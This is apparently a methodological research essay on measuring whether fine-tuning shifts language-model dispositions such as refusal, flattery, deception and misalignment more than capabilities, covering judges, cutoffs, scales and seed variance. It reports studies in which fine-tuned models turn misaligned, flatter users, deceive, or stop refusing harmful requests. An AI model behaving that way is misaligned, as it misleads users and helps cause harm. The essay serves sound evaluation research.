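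Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, added that a jump can depend on the seed. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, depending on whether they had learned a method that worked on longer numbers. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher with one run per size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to land in the successful cluster.

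They found similar clusters in a real language model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced part of each copy's final layers with random weights, and retrained it on a mixture of MMLU questions and news. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of copies scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the copies in the lower cluster were not giving valid multiple-choice answers. The clusters are real, but they partly reflect whether a copy had learned the answer format rather than what it knew.

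Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found jumps that do not depend on multiple-choice formats. They studied the fifty pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues released. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The model's probability for the correct next number stayed very low and then shot up between two saved checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied from seed to seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. The researchers then took certain attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model draws on, from just after the jump and copied them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the jump reflects a change inside the model.

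Continuous scores therefore remove the spread that a cutoff creates but keep the spread that comes from runs learning different things. To tell which kind of spread a yes/no score reflects, the researcher can plot the margin for every run. A single cluster near zero means the cutoff is exaggerating small differences, while two well-separated clusters mean the runs really differ. Three or five runs are too few to tell these patterns apart. None of these experiments included a disposition.

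### Judges and cutoffs

A judge can make many more errors than an answer key. EMERGE uses answer keys and fixed rules to score capability, and two language models to judge the eight behaviors. Each judge's agreement with a human annotator averaged a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. On deception, it was only 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, although these figures are rough because there were only around 22 labeled responses per behavior. Deception was also the behavior that shifted most in nine of the thirteen datasets, so the largest shifts in the benchmark are among the hardest to measure. The two judges agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.80) than with the human, which suggests that they share some errors that averaging their results will not remove.

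If a judge catches a share $s$ of the responses that show a behavior and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\text{measured shift} = (s - f) \times \text{true shift}$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, a true shift of 30 points in flattery appears as 21 points. An algebra test with a reliable answer key would show the full 30 points for an equal shift in accuracy. Judge errors can also change the measured rate when the true rate stays the same. Suppose 20% of responses are flattering both before and after a fine-tune, but the new model writes more warmly and $f$ rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The measured flattery rate then rises by 8 points.

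Most judges give a score, and the researcher chooses a cutoff. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses from a model fine-tuned on bad legal advice, using a scale from 0 to 100 on which low scores mean misaligned. The misalignment rate was 27% if only scores below 30 counted and 42% if a score of exactly 30 counted too. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, the rate was 33% with either cutoff. The rate also depended on the judge, and on one set of responses it was 3.7% with GPT-4o mini and 8.0% with GPT-5 mini.

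Other checks are more reassuring about the direction of effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cutoffs, from 20 to 40, to 509,453 scored responses. At every cutoff, misalignment changed in the same direction in more than 96% of cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) had two judges score the same responses from models trained on insecure code and models trained on secure code. Both gave the insecure-code models higher average scores, but the difference was 1.04 points with one judge and 0.54 with the other.

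To test only whether a fine-tune increased misalignment, agreement on the direction may be enough. But $R_{\text{shift}}$ depends on the size of each effect, so switching between those two judges would nearly halve or double it. Results in EMERGE, which uses probability-weighted scores, were more stable. Across fifteen combinations of cutoffs, the standard deviation of each model's average shift was 3% to 12% of its mean, except for one model that hardly shifted.

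### Response limits and prompt wording

A capability test can go wrong even when it has an answer key. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model to check its work and admit uncertainty. At first, both disposition and capability seemed to improve. The score for handling uncertainty rose by 33.9 points, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 14.6% to 29.9%. Sadasivan had already drafted a paper about these gains when a second evaluation reversed both.

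| Evaluation | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, at most 512 tokens per response | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| Programming, at most 1,024 tokens per response | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Handling uncertainty, identical judge prompts | 12.39 out of 25 | 12.07 out of 25 |

Doubling the limit raised the original model's score by 21 points but did not raise the fine-tuned model's, so the shorter limit must have cut off many of the original model's solutions. In the first test of uncertainty, the judge's prompts differed between the two models, and the judge rewarded cautious phrases whether or not caution was appropriate. The final differences are not very certain either, because the 8-point loss amounts to 13 of the 164 programming problems and the difference in handling uncertainty is tiny. The study does show that a flaw in the test can produce a large apparent gain in either kind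 of trait.

Prompt wording is another such flaw. In one five-day project, researchers reworded prompts in 26 ways and tested 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. The effects were mostly inconsistent between models and tests. But rewording changed almost every model's sycophancy score by more than repeating the original prompt did, and presenting a situation as hypothetical reliably increased sycophancy. The researchers used only two or three base prompts per test and didn't measure any capabilities, so the results can't show whether dispositions depend on wording more than capabilities do.

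Capability scores certainly depend on the question format too. Madaan and colleagues gave their ten models the MMLU questions in two formats. In the standard format, the model sees four lettered options and chooses a letter. In the cloze format, the researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each option. Average accuracy was 25.9% in the standard format, about chance, and 37.5% in the cloze format. The spread across seeds, averaged over training, was 0.57 points in the standard format and 0.22 in the cloze format. Much stronger models score higher in the standard format. Llama 3 70B got 78.7% with it and 60.6% with cloze.

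The number of wordings can bias a comparison even if wording affects both traits equally. Suppose a trait's general level has a spread of 3 points across runs, and each run also responds to each particular wording in its own way, with a further standard deviation of 6 points. With $W$ wordings, the measured spread is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{6^2}{W}} \text{ points}$$

which is 6.7 points for one wording and 3.6 for nine. A disposition tested with one wording would look almost twice as sensitive as a capability tested with nine.

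### Scoring both traits at every level

The remedy is to score both traits at the same levels of detail. Here is how this could work for flattery and algebra.

| Level | Flattery | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Log-probability of praising a bad poem minus that of criticizing it | Log-probability of the right answer minus that of a common wrong one |
| Single items | Whether each response flatters | Whether each answer is right |
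| Totals | Rate over 400 items | Accuracy over 400 items |

Comparisons should stay within a row. Madaan and colleagues' results on ARC-C, a science test, show how far off a comparison between rows could be. For the same models and questions, the standard deviation across seeds at the end of training was 0.87 points for accuracy but only 0.07 points for the probability score. A researcher who used yes/no scores for a disposition and probabilities for science knowledge could therefore introduce a twelvefold asymmetry.

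Madaan and colleagues recommend continuous scores because they are less noisy. On all ten tests they compared, the ratio of the average score to its standard deviation across seeds was higher for the continuous score than for accuracy. On ARC-C, the ratio was 382 for the continuous score and 46 for accuracy. But this calculation favors continuous scores, because a model that divides its probability evenly among four options gets 0.25, and the average continuous score on ARC-C was only 0.268. Subtracting the chance level from both averages lowers the ratios to 26 for the continuous score and 17 for accuracy. On HellaSwag, the same correction gives about 230 for the continuous score and 390 for accuracy. Continuous scores are often better at detecting small differences between models, but not always, which is another reason to report every level.

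EMERGE's software includes three ways to score dispositions without a judge, although Domingues and colleagues didn't use them for their main results. One presents an aligned and a misaligned response as lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. Another compares the average log-probability per token of the two full responses, so that a short refusal has no automatic advantage over a long answer. The third supplies the beginning of a response and compares the probabilities of the first token where the two versions differ. Any of these would work just as well for right and wrong algebra answers.

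Such scores can be misleading if a fine-tuned model refuses as often as before but in different words, because the probability of one fixed refusal would then fall. Using several phrasings of each response reduces this problem, and researchers can check the scores against the rate of refusals in freely written responses.

Totals can hide large differences between models, as the comparison of refusal rates with refusal profiles showed. In the EMERGE experiments, Domingues and colleagues also gave each fine-tuned model the eight questions that most earlier studies had used. On those questions, 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models had identical misalignment rates. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one of the eight behaviors differed by more than 20% of the possible increase. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0 on the eight questions, even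 though discrimination had risen by 18% of the possible increase.

The tests should also match in other ways:

- Both traits get the same number of items, prompt wordings and responses per prompt. If only 400 good flattery items exist, the algebra test should use 400 questions.
- The response limit is high enough that almost no response reaches it, and the researcher reports how many do, for each model and trait.
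- People label a sample of responses for both traits, before and after the perturbation. For algebra, this reveals correct answers that the scoring software failed to recognize.
- The judge also grades some of the algebra answers without seeing the key. If algebra looks much less stable when the judge grades it, part of the apparent instability of flattery probably comes from the judge too.

### Divergence between runs

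One yardstick needs no judge, answer key or cutoff. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much two runs differ in the probabilities they give to the next token. If one run gives token $s$ the probability $p(s)$ and the other gives it $q(s)$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

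The measure is 0 when the runs agree exactly. The researchers averaged it over pairs of runs and over many pieces of text. They used five seeds for each of five model sizes, from the same collection that Baherwani and colleagues studied. Early in training, the runs became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they grew apart, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended up about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

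The calculation is the same for prompts about flattery and prompts about algebra, so it has no built-in bias toward either kind of trait. If two runs agree with a user's false claim 60% and 50% of the time, their divergence on that choice is 0.02. The divergence is the same if they answer an algebra question correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The same method could measure how much fine-tuning shifts a model by comparing each fine-tuned model with the original.

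But the measure counts every difference in wording. If one run begins its answers with "Sure" and another with "Certainly", the divergence may be large although neither trait has changed. To avoid this, a researcher could adapt an experiment in which Fehlauer and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and rescaled the probabilities of each pair to add up to 1 before computing the divergence. The pairs could instead be a flattering and a critical response, or a right and a wrong answer.

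The test texts for refusal and chemistry knowledge should also have similar word frequencies, because runs agreed much better on common words and on function words such as "the" than on rare words, nouns and verbs. Refusals often consist of stock phrases of common words, whereas a chemistry answer may contain rare technical terms. Chemistry could therefore show more divergence even if the two traits were equally sensitive to training details.

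The divergence can also differ for gaps of the same size. It is 0.02 between 60% and 50%, but 0.05 between 95% and 85%. The formula works only if both models divide text into the same tokens, which rules out many comparisons between companies' models, but not between training runs that use the same recipe. Fehlauer and colleagues tested models with at most 410 million parameters on a small sample of English text, and they did not compare dispositions with capabilities.

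## Putting both effects on a common scale

A ten-point change in refusal rate and a ten-point change in accuracy can differ greatly in size. A model whose refusal rate falls from 99% to 89% complies with harmful requests eleven times as often as before. If the rate falls from 55% to 45%, the model complies only 1.2 times as often. On a knowledge test with four options per question, a fall from 35% to 25% leaves the model no better than guessing. The ratio $R_{\text{shift}}$ divides one such change by another, so its value depends on the scale $g$ the researcher uses for the scores.

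*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an asymmetry large enough to make a good test case. The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight chat models on benign examples without harmful requests or refusals. The table gives the scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when fine-tuning adjusted all the weights. "Refusal" is the share of harmful requests that did not draw an unsafe response, according to a judge. ARC-Easy tests school science, and BoolQ consists of yes/no questions.

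| Test | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 93.8% | 24.6% | 28.8% |
| MMLU | 68.64% | 55.01% | 27.97% |
| ARC-Easy | 82.15% | 70.37% | 55.43% |
| BoolQ | 83.70% | 75.32% | 72.60% |

After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the refusal rate had fallen by 69 percentage points and the MMLU score by 14. Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning disrupts safety disproportionately. They report these results only as raw percentages, so the conversions to other scales in this section are new calculations from their scores.

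### Differences that a change of scale removes

Here is a smaller example with invented scores.

| Trait | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Failures multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60% | 40% | −20 | −0.81 | 1.5 |
| Algebra | 90% | 80% | −10 | −0.81 | 2 |

Refusal fell twice as far as algebra in points, but both fell by the same amount in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Algebra changed more when measured by the growth in failures. The scores have the same order on all three scales, and only the distances between them differ.

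Statisticians call a difference between two effects an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which interactions depend on the scale. In one of his examples, people recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and recall falls further in one condition than in the other. The larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forget faster in that condition, because psychologists rarely know the function that connects recall to the information stored in memory. Loftus drew four possible increasing functions. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

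If researchers know only that a higher score means more of the underlying quantity, the only interactions they can trust are those in which the effects cross over. For two traits that both fall, a crossover means that one starts higher than the other and ends lower. Suppose refusal falls from $r_0$ to $r_1$ and accuracy falls from $a_0$ to $a_1$, with $r_0 > a_0 > a_1 > r_1$. For any increasing function $g$,

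$$g(r_0) - g(r_1) = [g(r_0) - g(a_0)] + [g(a_0) - g(a_1)] + [g(a_1) - g(r_1)]$$

Every bracket is positive and the middle one is the fall in accuracy, so refusal falls further than accuracy on every such scale. In the invented example, neither fall covers the other's whole range. Only algebra passes through the region between 80% and 90%, so stretching that region can make algebra's fall arbitrarily large. An interaction of this kind is removable, meaning that a change of scale can eliminate it.

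The Llama results after 100 examples pass Loftus's test. Refusal fell from 93.8% to 24.6%, and MMLU's fall from 68.6% to 55.0% lies entirely within that range, so refusal fell further on any common scale that keeps the scores in order. After 5,000 examples, MMLU ended 0.8 points below refusal, so MMLU's fall would be the larger one on some of those scales.

However, the rule assumes that the same function $g$ applies to all four scores. That was reasonable for Loftus, whose scores were all recall probabilities. Refusal and accuracy measure different things, and each may need its own function. For example, correcting for guessing changes MMLU but not refusal. In the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 5,000 examples lowered refusal from 92.7% to 42.1% and MMLU from 74.3% to 50.6%, which is a crossover. After correction for guessing, MMLU falls from 65.7% to 34.1%, and there is no crossover.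 If each trait can be put on any increasing scale, a researcher can make any two falls equal. A crossover is therefore strong evidence only if there is a good reason to put both traits on the same scale.

Rescaling each measure separately doesn't change whether it rose or fell, as long as the new scale is increasing. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA instead of adjusting all the weights, training on 100 examples raised Llama's refusal rate from 93.8% to 97.6% and lowered its MMLU score from 68.6% to 68.2%. Those directions would be the same on any increasing scale, but $R_{\text{shift}}$ uses absolute values, and the scale still determines which of the two changes is larger.

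Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, restated the rule for psychologists, who had mostly forgotten it. In one of their examples, a 100-kilometer drive, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only 14. Equal increases in speed save different amounts of time, though speed and travel time are both valid measures. When they showed 100 psychology students and staff a graph of a removable interaction, only four recognized the problem. They also classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found only four that no change of scale could remove.

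Cases in which one effect is exactly zero form a borderline category. Many claims about dispositions belong here because they report that a disposition changed while capability did not. A change of zero stays zero on every scale, so if capability truly didn't change, the disposition changed more on any scale. But a nonsignificant result doesn't establish that capability was unchanged, especially if the capability score was already at chance or near 100%, where a test can hardly detect a change.

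A researcher can plan for a crossover. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse on measurement*, note that in designs like these, only the smallest effect could vanish on another scale. They recommend choosing conditions so that the effect of interest is not the smallest. For refusal and algebra, this means picking items on which refusal starts with a slightly higher score than algebra. If refusal then ends with a lower score than algebra, the scores have crossed.

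With at least three traits and three training recipes, an interaction can be impossible to remove even without a crossover. Here is one of Loftus's numerical examples, rewritten as percentage scores for traits $r$, $q$ and $p$ under recipes $a$, $b$ and $c$.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| $q$ | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| $p$ | 10 | 35 | 55 |

If some common scale removed the interaction, each score on that scale would be a value for the trait plus a value for the recipe. Because 70 is more than 65, $r + b > q + c$. Because 45 is more than 35, $q + a > p + b$. Adding these and canceling $q$ and $b$ gives $r + a > p + c$, but the table has 50 for $r + a$ and 55 for $p + c$. So no common scale can remove this interaction, even though all the rows have the same order and so do all the columns.

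### When one test discriminates better

Clinical psychologists have a related problem. People with schizophrenia do worse than other people on almost any task (Yoon, Sheremata and colleagues, 2013, *Windows to the soul*), so poor performance on one task doesn't reveal a specific deficit. Researchers therefore look for tasks on which patients do especially badly. But Chapman and Chapman warned in 1973 that differences between the tests can produce this pattern. If one test is more reliable than another, less able people will show a larger deficit on it, even if the two underlying abilities are equally impaired.

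A fine-tune that damages everything slightly could produce the same illusion in a language model. Suppose a model scores 50% on two refusal tests. In the first, it refuses each request half the time. In the second, it refuses half of the requests 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. If the fine-tune then lowers the log-odds of refusal by 1 on every request, the first score falls to 27% and the second to 49%. The change in log-odds is the same in both tests, but the first score drops about twenty times as much.

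The property that differs here is discriminating power, a test's ability to register real differences. Psychologists usually estimate it by the true-score variance:

$$\text{true-score variance} = \alpha s^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the total score across people, $s_i^2$ is the variance of the score on item $i$, and $K$ is the number of items. Coefficient alpha, $\alpha$, estimates reliability. If the items vary independently, $s^2$ equals the sum of the item variances and $\alpha$ is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the closer $\alpha$ comes to 1.

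Imagine two ten-item tests taken by the same group of models, where every item has a variance of 0.2.

| Test | Variance of the total | $\alpha$ | True-score variance | True standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 8 | 0.83 | 6.7 | 2.6 items |
| Algebra | 3 | 0.37 | 1.1 | 1.1 items |

A perturbation that moves both traits by one true standard deviation will change the flattery score by 2.6 items and the algebra score by 1.1. Flattery will look more than twice as sensitive only because its test discriminates better.

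The calculation can also rule out this explanation. Lesh, Westphal and colleagues (2013), in *Proactive and reactive cognitive control and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, compared patients with schizophrenia and healthy people on two tests of mental control. The patients' deficit was larger on the first test. On the most demanding trials, true-score variance was 2.7 for the first test and 15.8 for the second, so better discrimination was unlikely to explain the larger deficit.

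Researchers can also be too quick to call two tests equivalent. In *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues (2013) calculated a discriminating power of 33 for a verbal memory task and 49 for a spatial one. They treated the tasks as equally sensitive because the difference was not statistically significant. But 24 participants were too few to show that the tasks were equally sensitive when one value was almost 50% higher than the other.

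True-score variance is also an imperfect guide to discriminating power. In the simulations in *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010), it explained only about 10% of the variation in an ideal index of discriminating power. That index also depended on difficulty and the number of items. Chapman and Chapman recommended matching tests on much more than reliability, including the shape of the score distribution and the spread of item difficulties, with only healthy people as the reference group.

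For language models, the equivalent reference group is a set of unperturbed models. Reruns of a single recipe are the wrong choice for estimating $R_{\text{spread}}$, because their true-score variance is the square of the spread $\sigma_t$, and matching two tests on it would remove the difference the researcher wants to measure. It is better to match the tests on item difficulty, or on variance across models from many different recipes.

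### Six candidate scales

In these formulas, $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores before and after the perturbation, as fractions. $c$ is the guessing rate, and $u$ is the score before the model learned the trait.

| Scale | Formula | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points | $s_1 - s_0$ | Describing what users will experience |
| Chance-corrected points | $\dfrac{s_1 - s_0}{1 - c}$ | Tests on which guessing earns points |
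| Log-odds | $\ln\dfrac{s_1}{1-s_1} - \ln\dfrac{s_0}{1-s_0}$ | Scores that start at different levels |
| Reference standard deviations | $\dfrac{s_1 - s_0}{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{ref}}}$ | Tests with unrelated units |
| Share of trained gain lost | $\dfrac{s_0 - s_1}{s_0 - u}$ | Traits taught in a known stage |
| Dose to halve | Smallest dose at which $s_1 - u \le \tfrac{1}{2}(s_0 - u)$ | Comparing how early traits decline |

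In raw points, a fall from 99% to 89% counts the same as a fall from 55% to 45%, and nothing corrects for guessing. The chance-corrected score, $(s-c)/(1-c)$, solves the second problem, where $s$ is the raw score and $c$ is the score expected from guessing. With four options, Llama's MMLU drop from 68.64% to 55.01% becomes a drop from 58.2% to 40.0%, or 18 points instead of 14. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly, but real models may favor the first option or eliminate one wrong answer. Refusal has no obvious guessing rate, so setting $c$ to zero for it is a judgment call.

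Log-odds have a natural interpretation for a single request with two possible responses, where they equal the refusal margin from the discussion of granularity. For Llama after 100 benign examples, refusal changed by

$$\ln\frac{0.246}{0.754} - \ln\frac{0.938}{0.062} = -1.12 - 2.72 = -3.84$$

and MMLU, after correction for guessing, changed by

$$\ln\frac{0.400}{0.600} - \ln\frac{0.582}{0.418} = -0.40 - 0.33 \approx -0.74$$

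After 5,000 examples, the log-odds had changed by −3.6 for refusal and −3.5 for MMLU, so the asymmetry had almost disappeared. But MMLU was then only three points above chance, where small differences in score produce large differences in log-odds. If the raw score had been one point higher or lower, the MMLU change would have been −3.2 or −3.9. Without the correction for guessing, MMLU would have changed by only −1.7, and refusal would still look twice as sensitive.

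Log-odds have no finite value at 0% or 100%. Guo and colleagues also trained versions of both models to refuse more, and these gave no unsafe responses before the benign fine-tuning. A standard fix adds half a response to each count. Perfect refusal then becomes $\ln(330.5/0.5) = 6.5$ with 330 requests, but 4.2 with 33. One of these Llama models later refused 40.4% of requests, a log-odds of −0.4. Its change would be −6.9 with 330 requests and −4.6 with 33, even though it started with perfect refusal in both cases.

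Dividing by a standard deviation puts any two tests in the same units, but the result depends on which reference models the researcher picks. Suppose refusal has a standard deviation of 10 points across popular chat models. Llama's 69-point fall is then 6.9 standard deviations. If the reference set also includes pretrained models that hardly refuse anything, the standard deviation might be 30 points, and the same fall is 2.3 standard deviations. Researchers comparing shifts can avoid this arbitrary choice by using the standard deviation across reruns of one recipe. This doesn't work for comparing spreads, because each trait's spread would be divided by itself and always equal 1.

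To calculate what share of a trained gain was lost, we need a score from before the model learned the trait. Guo and colleagues did not test the pretrained models, so the nearest substitutes are chance accuracy of 25% for MMLU and zero for refusal. Measured from these baselines, Llama kept 26% of its refusal score and 69% of its MMLU score after 100 examples. After 5,000 examples, it kept 31% of its refusal score and 7% of its MMLU score, so it had lost a larger share of the capability.

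The dose needed to halve a trait's score shows the order in which traits decline. Refusal had lost more than half its score by 100 examples. MMLU lost half somewhere between 100 and 5,000 examples, at roughly 330 if the score fell evenly with the logarithm of the dose. ARC-Easy and BoolQ had not lost half by 5,000. This measure requires tests at many doses and is undefined for a trait that never loses half its score. It also depends on the scale, since half of a score in points is not half of it in log-odds. When the two traits come from different fine-tunes, the doses also need to be matched.

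### How the verdict changes with scale and dose

The next table gives the ratio of the change in refusal to the change in MMLU on four of these scales. Values above 1 mean refusal changed more than MMLU.

| Scale | Llama, 100 | Llama, 5,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw points | 5.1 | 1.6 | 12.4 | 2.1 |
| Chance-corrected points | 3.8 | 1.2 | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| Log-odds, MMLU chance-corrected | 5.2 | 1.0 | 11.9 | 2.2 |
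| Share lost | 2.4 | 0.74 | 6.6 | 1.1 |

After 100 examples, refusal moved more than the MMLU score on every scale in both models, although the ratio between the two changes varied by a factor of about two. After 5,000 examples, which of the two moved more in Llama depends on the scale. Refusal still moved more in Qwen, but the difference is small when measured by the share lost, since the model lost 55% of its refusal and 48% of its above-chance MMLU score.

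The choice of capability matters as much as the choice of scale. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, Llama kept 53% of its above-chance score on ARC-Easy and 67% on BoolQ, but only 7% on MMLU. One possible reason is that evaluation software commonly uses the lettered format for MMLU but the cloze format for ARC-Easy. Fine-tuning that disrupts the model's use of answer letters could push its MMLU score toward chance while leaving much of its knowledge intact. Testing MMLU in both formats would show whether this happened.

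The method of fine-tuning matters even more. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, Llama's refusal fell from 93.8% to 55.2%, while MMLU fell only from 68.6% to 65.3%. The ratio of the refusal drop to the MMLU drop is 11.6 in raw points, 13.9 in log-odds and 5.4 by the share lost. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same number of examples gave ratios between 0.74 and 1.6. LoRA probably changed the model less overall, which would fit with refusal declining early and capabilities declining only under heavier training. But with 100 examples LoRA raised refusal in both models, so refusal doesn't decline under every mild fine-tune.

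These ratios come from averages over two seeds, and Guo and colleagues do not report how much results varied between seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, results for the same kind of fine-tune with 100 random examples differ from the main results by 0.8 to 3.8 points. Variation of that size can't explain a 69-point fall in refusal, but it could easily determine whether refusal or MMLU ends up lower after 5,000 examples, when the two differ by 0.8 points.

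### Floors and ceilings

Between 100 and 5,000 examples, Llama's refusal rate rose slightly, from 24.6% to 28.8%, while its MMLU score fell almost to its floor of 25%. The ratio moved toward 1 because MMLU kept falling after refusal had stopped. It is therefore a poor measure of how quickly either trait began to decline. A model with a higher initial MMLU score might also have produced a different ratio because its score could fall further.

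Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list tests with floors and ceilings among the cases where interactions appear or disappear depending on the scale. Scores exactly at the limit are a more serious problem, because the test can no longer distinguish between different underlying levels. For example, in the memory experiment *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, nine of the 20 people who had studied the material only twice scored zero a week later. The test couldn't show whether some of those nine had forgotten more than others, so the floor may have hidden faster forgetting among the people who studied twice.

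If a test gives two models the same score, no rescaling can reveal a difference between them. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama to refuse more using 256 safety examples and another using about 10,000. Before the benign fine-tuning, neither gave an unsafe response, so both were at the test's ceiling. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the first refused 14.3% of harmful requests and the second 40.4%. The first lost many more percentage points, but the second may have started with a much stronger tendency to refuse than a test capped at 100% could register. It may therefore have lost just as much of that tendency, or more.

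The remedy is to change the items. The researcher can use a pilot run to find requests that the unperturbed model refuses about 70% of the time, and algebra problems that it solves about 70% of the time after correction for guessing. Both scores then have room to rise or fall. As with the choice of a checkpoint, the researcher should use one set of responses to select the items and another to measure the starting scores.

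### Skills taught just before the perturbation

Refusal might be fragile only because models learn it late, the confound discussed under what counts as a capability. Guo and colleagues included two controls that could address this. They fine-tuned each model on science questions from the SciQ dataset or on news material, then applied the same 100 benign examples. The news score measures how closely the model's answers overlap with reference answers.

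| Task and model | Original model | After teaching | After 100 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, Llama | 92.6 | 90.9 | 77.4 |
| SciQ, Qwen | 94.1 | 96.1 | 91.4 |
| News, Llama | 44.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| News, Qwen | 32.1 | 39.4 | 37.9 |

All of these losses are much smaller than the loss of refusal. But SciQ is a weak example of a capability learned late. Llama's SciQ score was lower after the teaching than before it, so the 13.5 points it then lost came from an ability it had before the teaching. Qwen gained 2 points on SciQ and lost 4.7, or 235% of the trained gain, which is not a meaningful share.

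The news task with Qwen is the only case where training clearly taught the model something. The model gained 7.3 points and then lost 1.5 of them, or 21%. This suggests that recency alone doesn't make a trait as fragile as refusal, but it is only one task in one model. The corresponding share for refusal isn't usable, because the original Qwen already refused 92.7% of harmful requests. Extra safety training could therefore add at most 7.3 points, while the benign examples then removed at least 67. A skill that starts near zero, such as solving a puzzle with invented rules, would give a much better comparison.

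The benign examples also all showed the model doing what the user asked, so they may not have been neutral between refusal and science.

### The proposed mechanism

Guo and colleagues explain the asymmetry by geometry. Let $\Delta\theta$ be a small change in the model's weights. It alters the probabilities of the model's responses to harmful requests by a KL divergence of about

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\,\Delta\theta$$

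where the Fisher matrix $F$ records how sharply those probabilities respond to each direction of change. A few directions account for most of the sharpness for refusal. In the original model, the sharpest accounted for 49% of the measured total, compared with 27% for SciQ. After 100 benign examples, the sharpness in part of the final layer had increased 11.2 times for refusal and 1.2 times for SciQ. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow route from this recognition to a refusal. In support, they found that ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe responses back to zero.

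The quick recovery fits this account well. The increase in sharpness is harder to interpret, because it partly follows from the fall in refusal. They estimated $F$ from the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. For a simple choice between two responses, the gradient with respect to the log-odds is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. Its square is 0.0025 when $p$ is 95% and 0.56 when $p$ is 25%, so the measured sharpness rises as refusals become unlikely, whatever caused the change. This can't be the whole explanation, since the sharpness fell in the middle layers. A fairer comparison would use refusal and science items with the same starting probabilities and check whether the sharpness measured before fine-tuning predicts which trait falls further.

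### Choosing the scale in advance

Even in a large sample, an interaction can depend on the scale of measurement. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, tested whether the effects of genes differ between men and women in about 300,000 people. For height in centimeters, the difference had a p-value of about $10^{-29}$, but it disappeared when they used the logarithm of height. Men are taller on average, so a gene that adds 1% to height in both sexes adds more centimeters in men. The same proportional effect can therefore produce a difference in centimeters. The difference for testosterone remained on nearly every scale they tried. Across 32 traits, 46% of the significant interactions with sex disappeared under some power transformation, and 23% disappeared under the logarithm.

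They tried the scales

$$g_\lambda(y) = \frac{y^\lambda - 1}{\lambda}$$

with $\lambda$ from −1 to 2, where $\lambda = 0$ stands for the logarithm. A test of dispositions could use the same approach, but not with this family alone. In simulations, these scales failed to remove an artificial interaction when the scores had passed through the inverse of the log-odds function, which squeezes them between 0 and 1. Refusal rates and accuracies have the same kind of limits, so log-odds belong among the scales to try.

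Costantino and colleagues suggest choosing the scale that makes the interactions smallest when there is no better reason to prefer another. This would be a demanding test of whether dispositions are more sensitive than capabilities, because it uses the scale most favorable to the claim that they are equally sensitive. It would be too demanding if the researcher could choose a separate scale for each trait, since some pair of scales always makes two falls equal.

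Researchers can reasonably name one main scale before the experiment and use others, such as raw points and the share of the original score lost, as checks. Log-odds, with accuracy corrected for guessing, are a good main scale if the items keep both traits' scores away from the floor and ceiling throughout. If refusal changes more than accuracy in log-odds but less by the share lost, the researcher should report that the ranking depends on the scale and give the scores before and after so that readers can try other scales.

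## Sample sizes and error bars for rare behaviors

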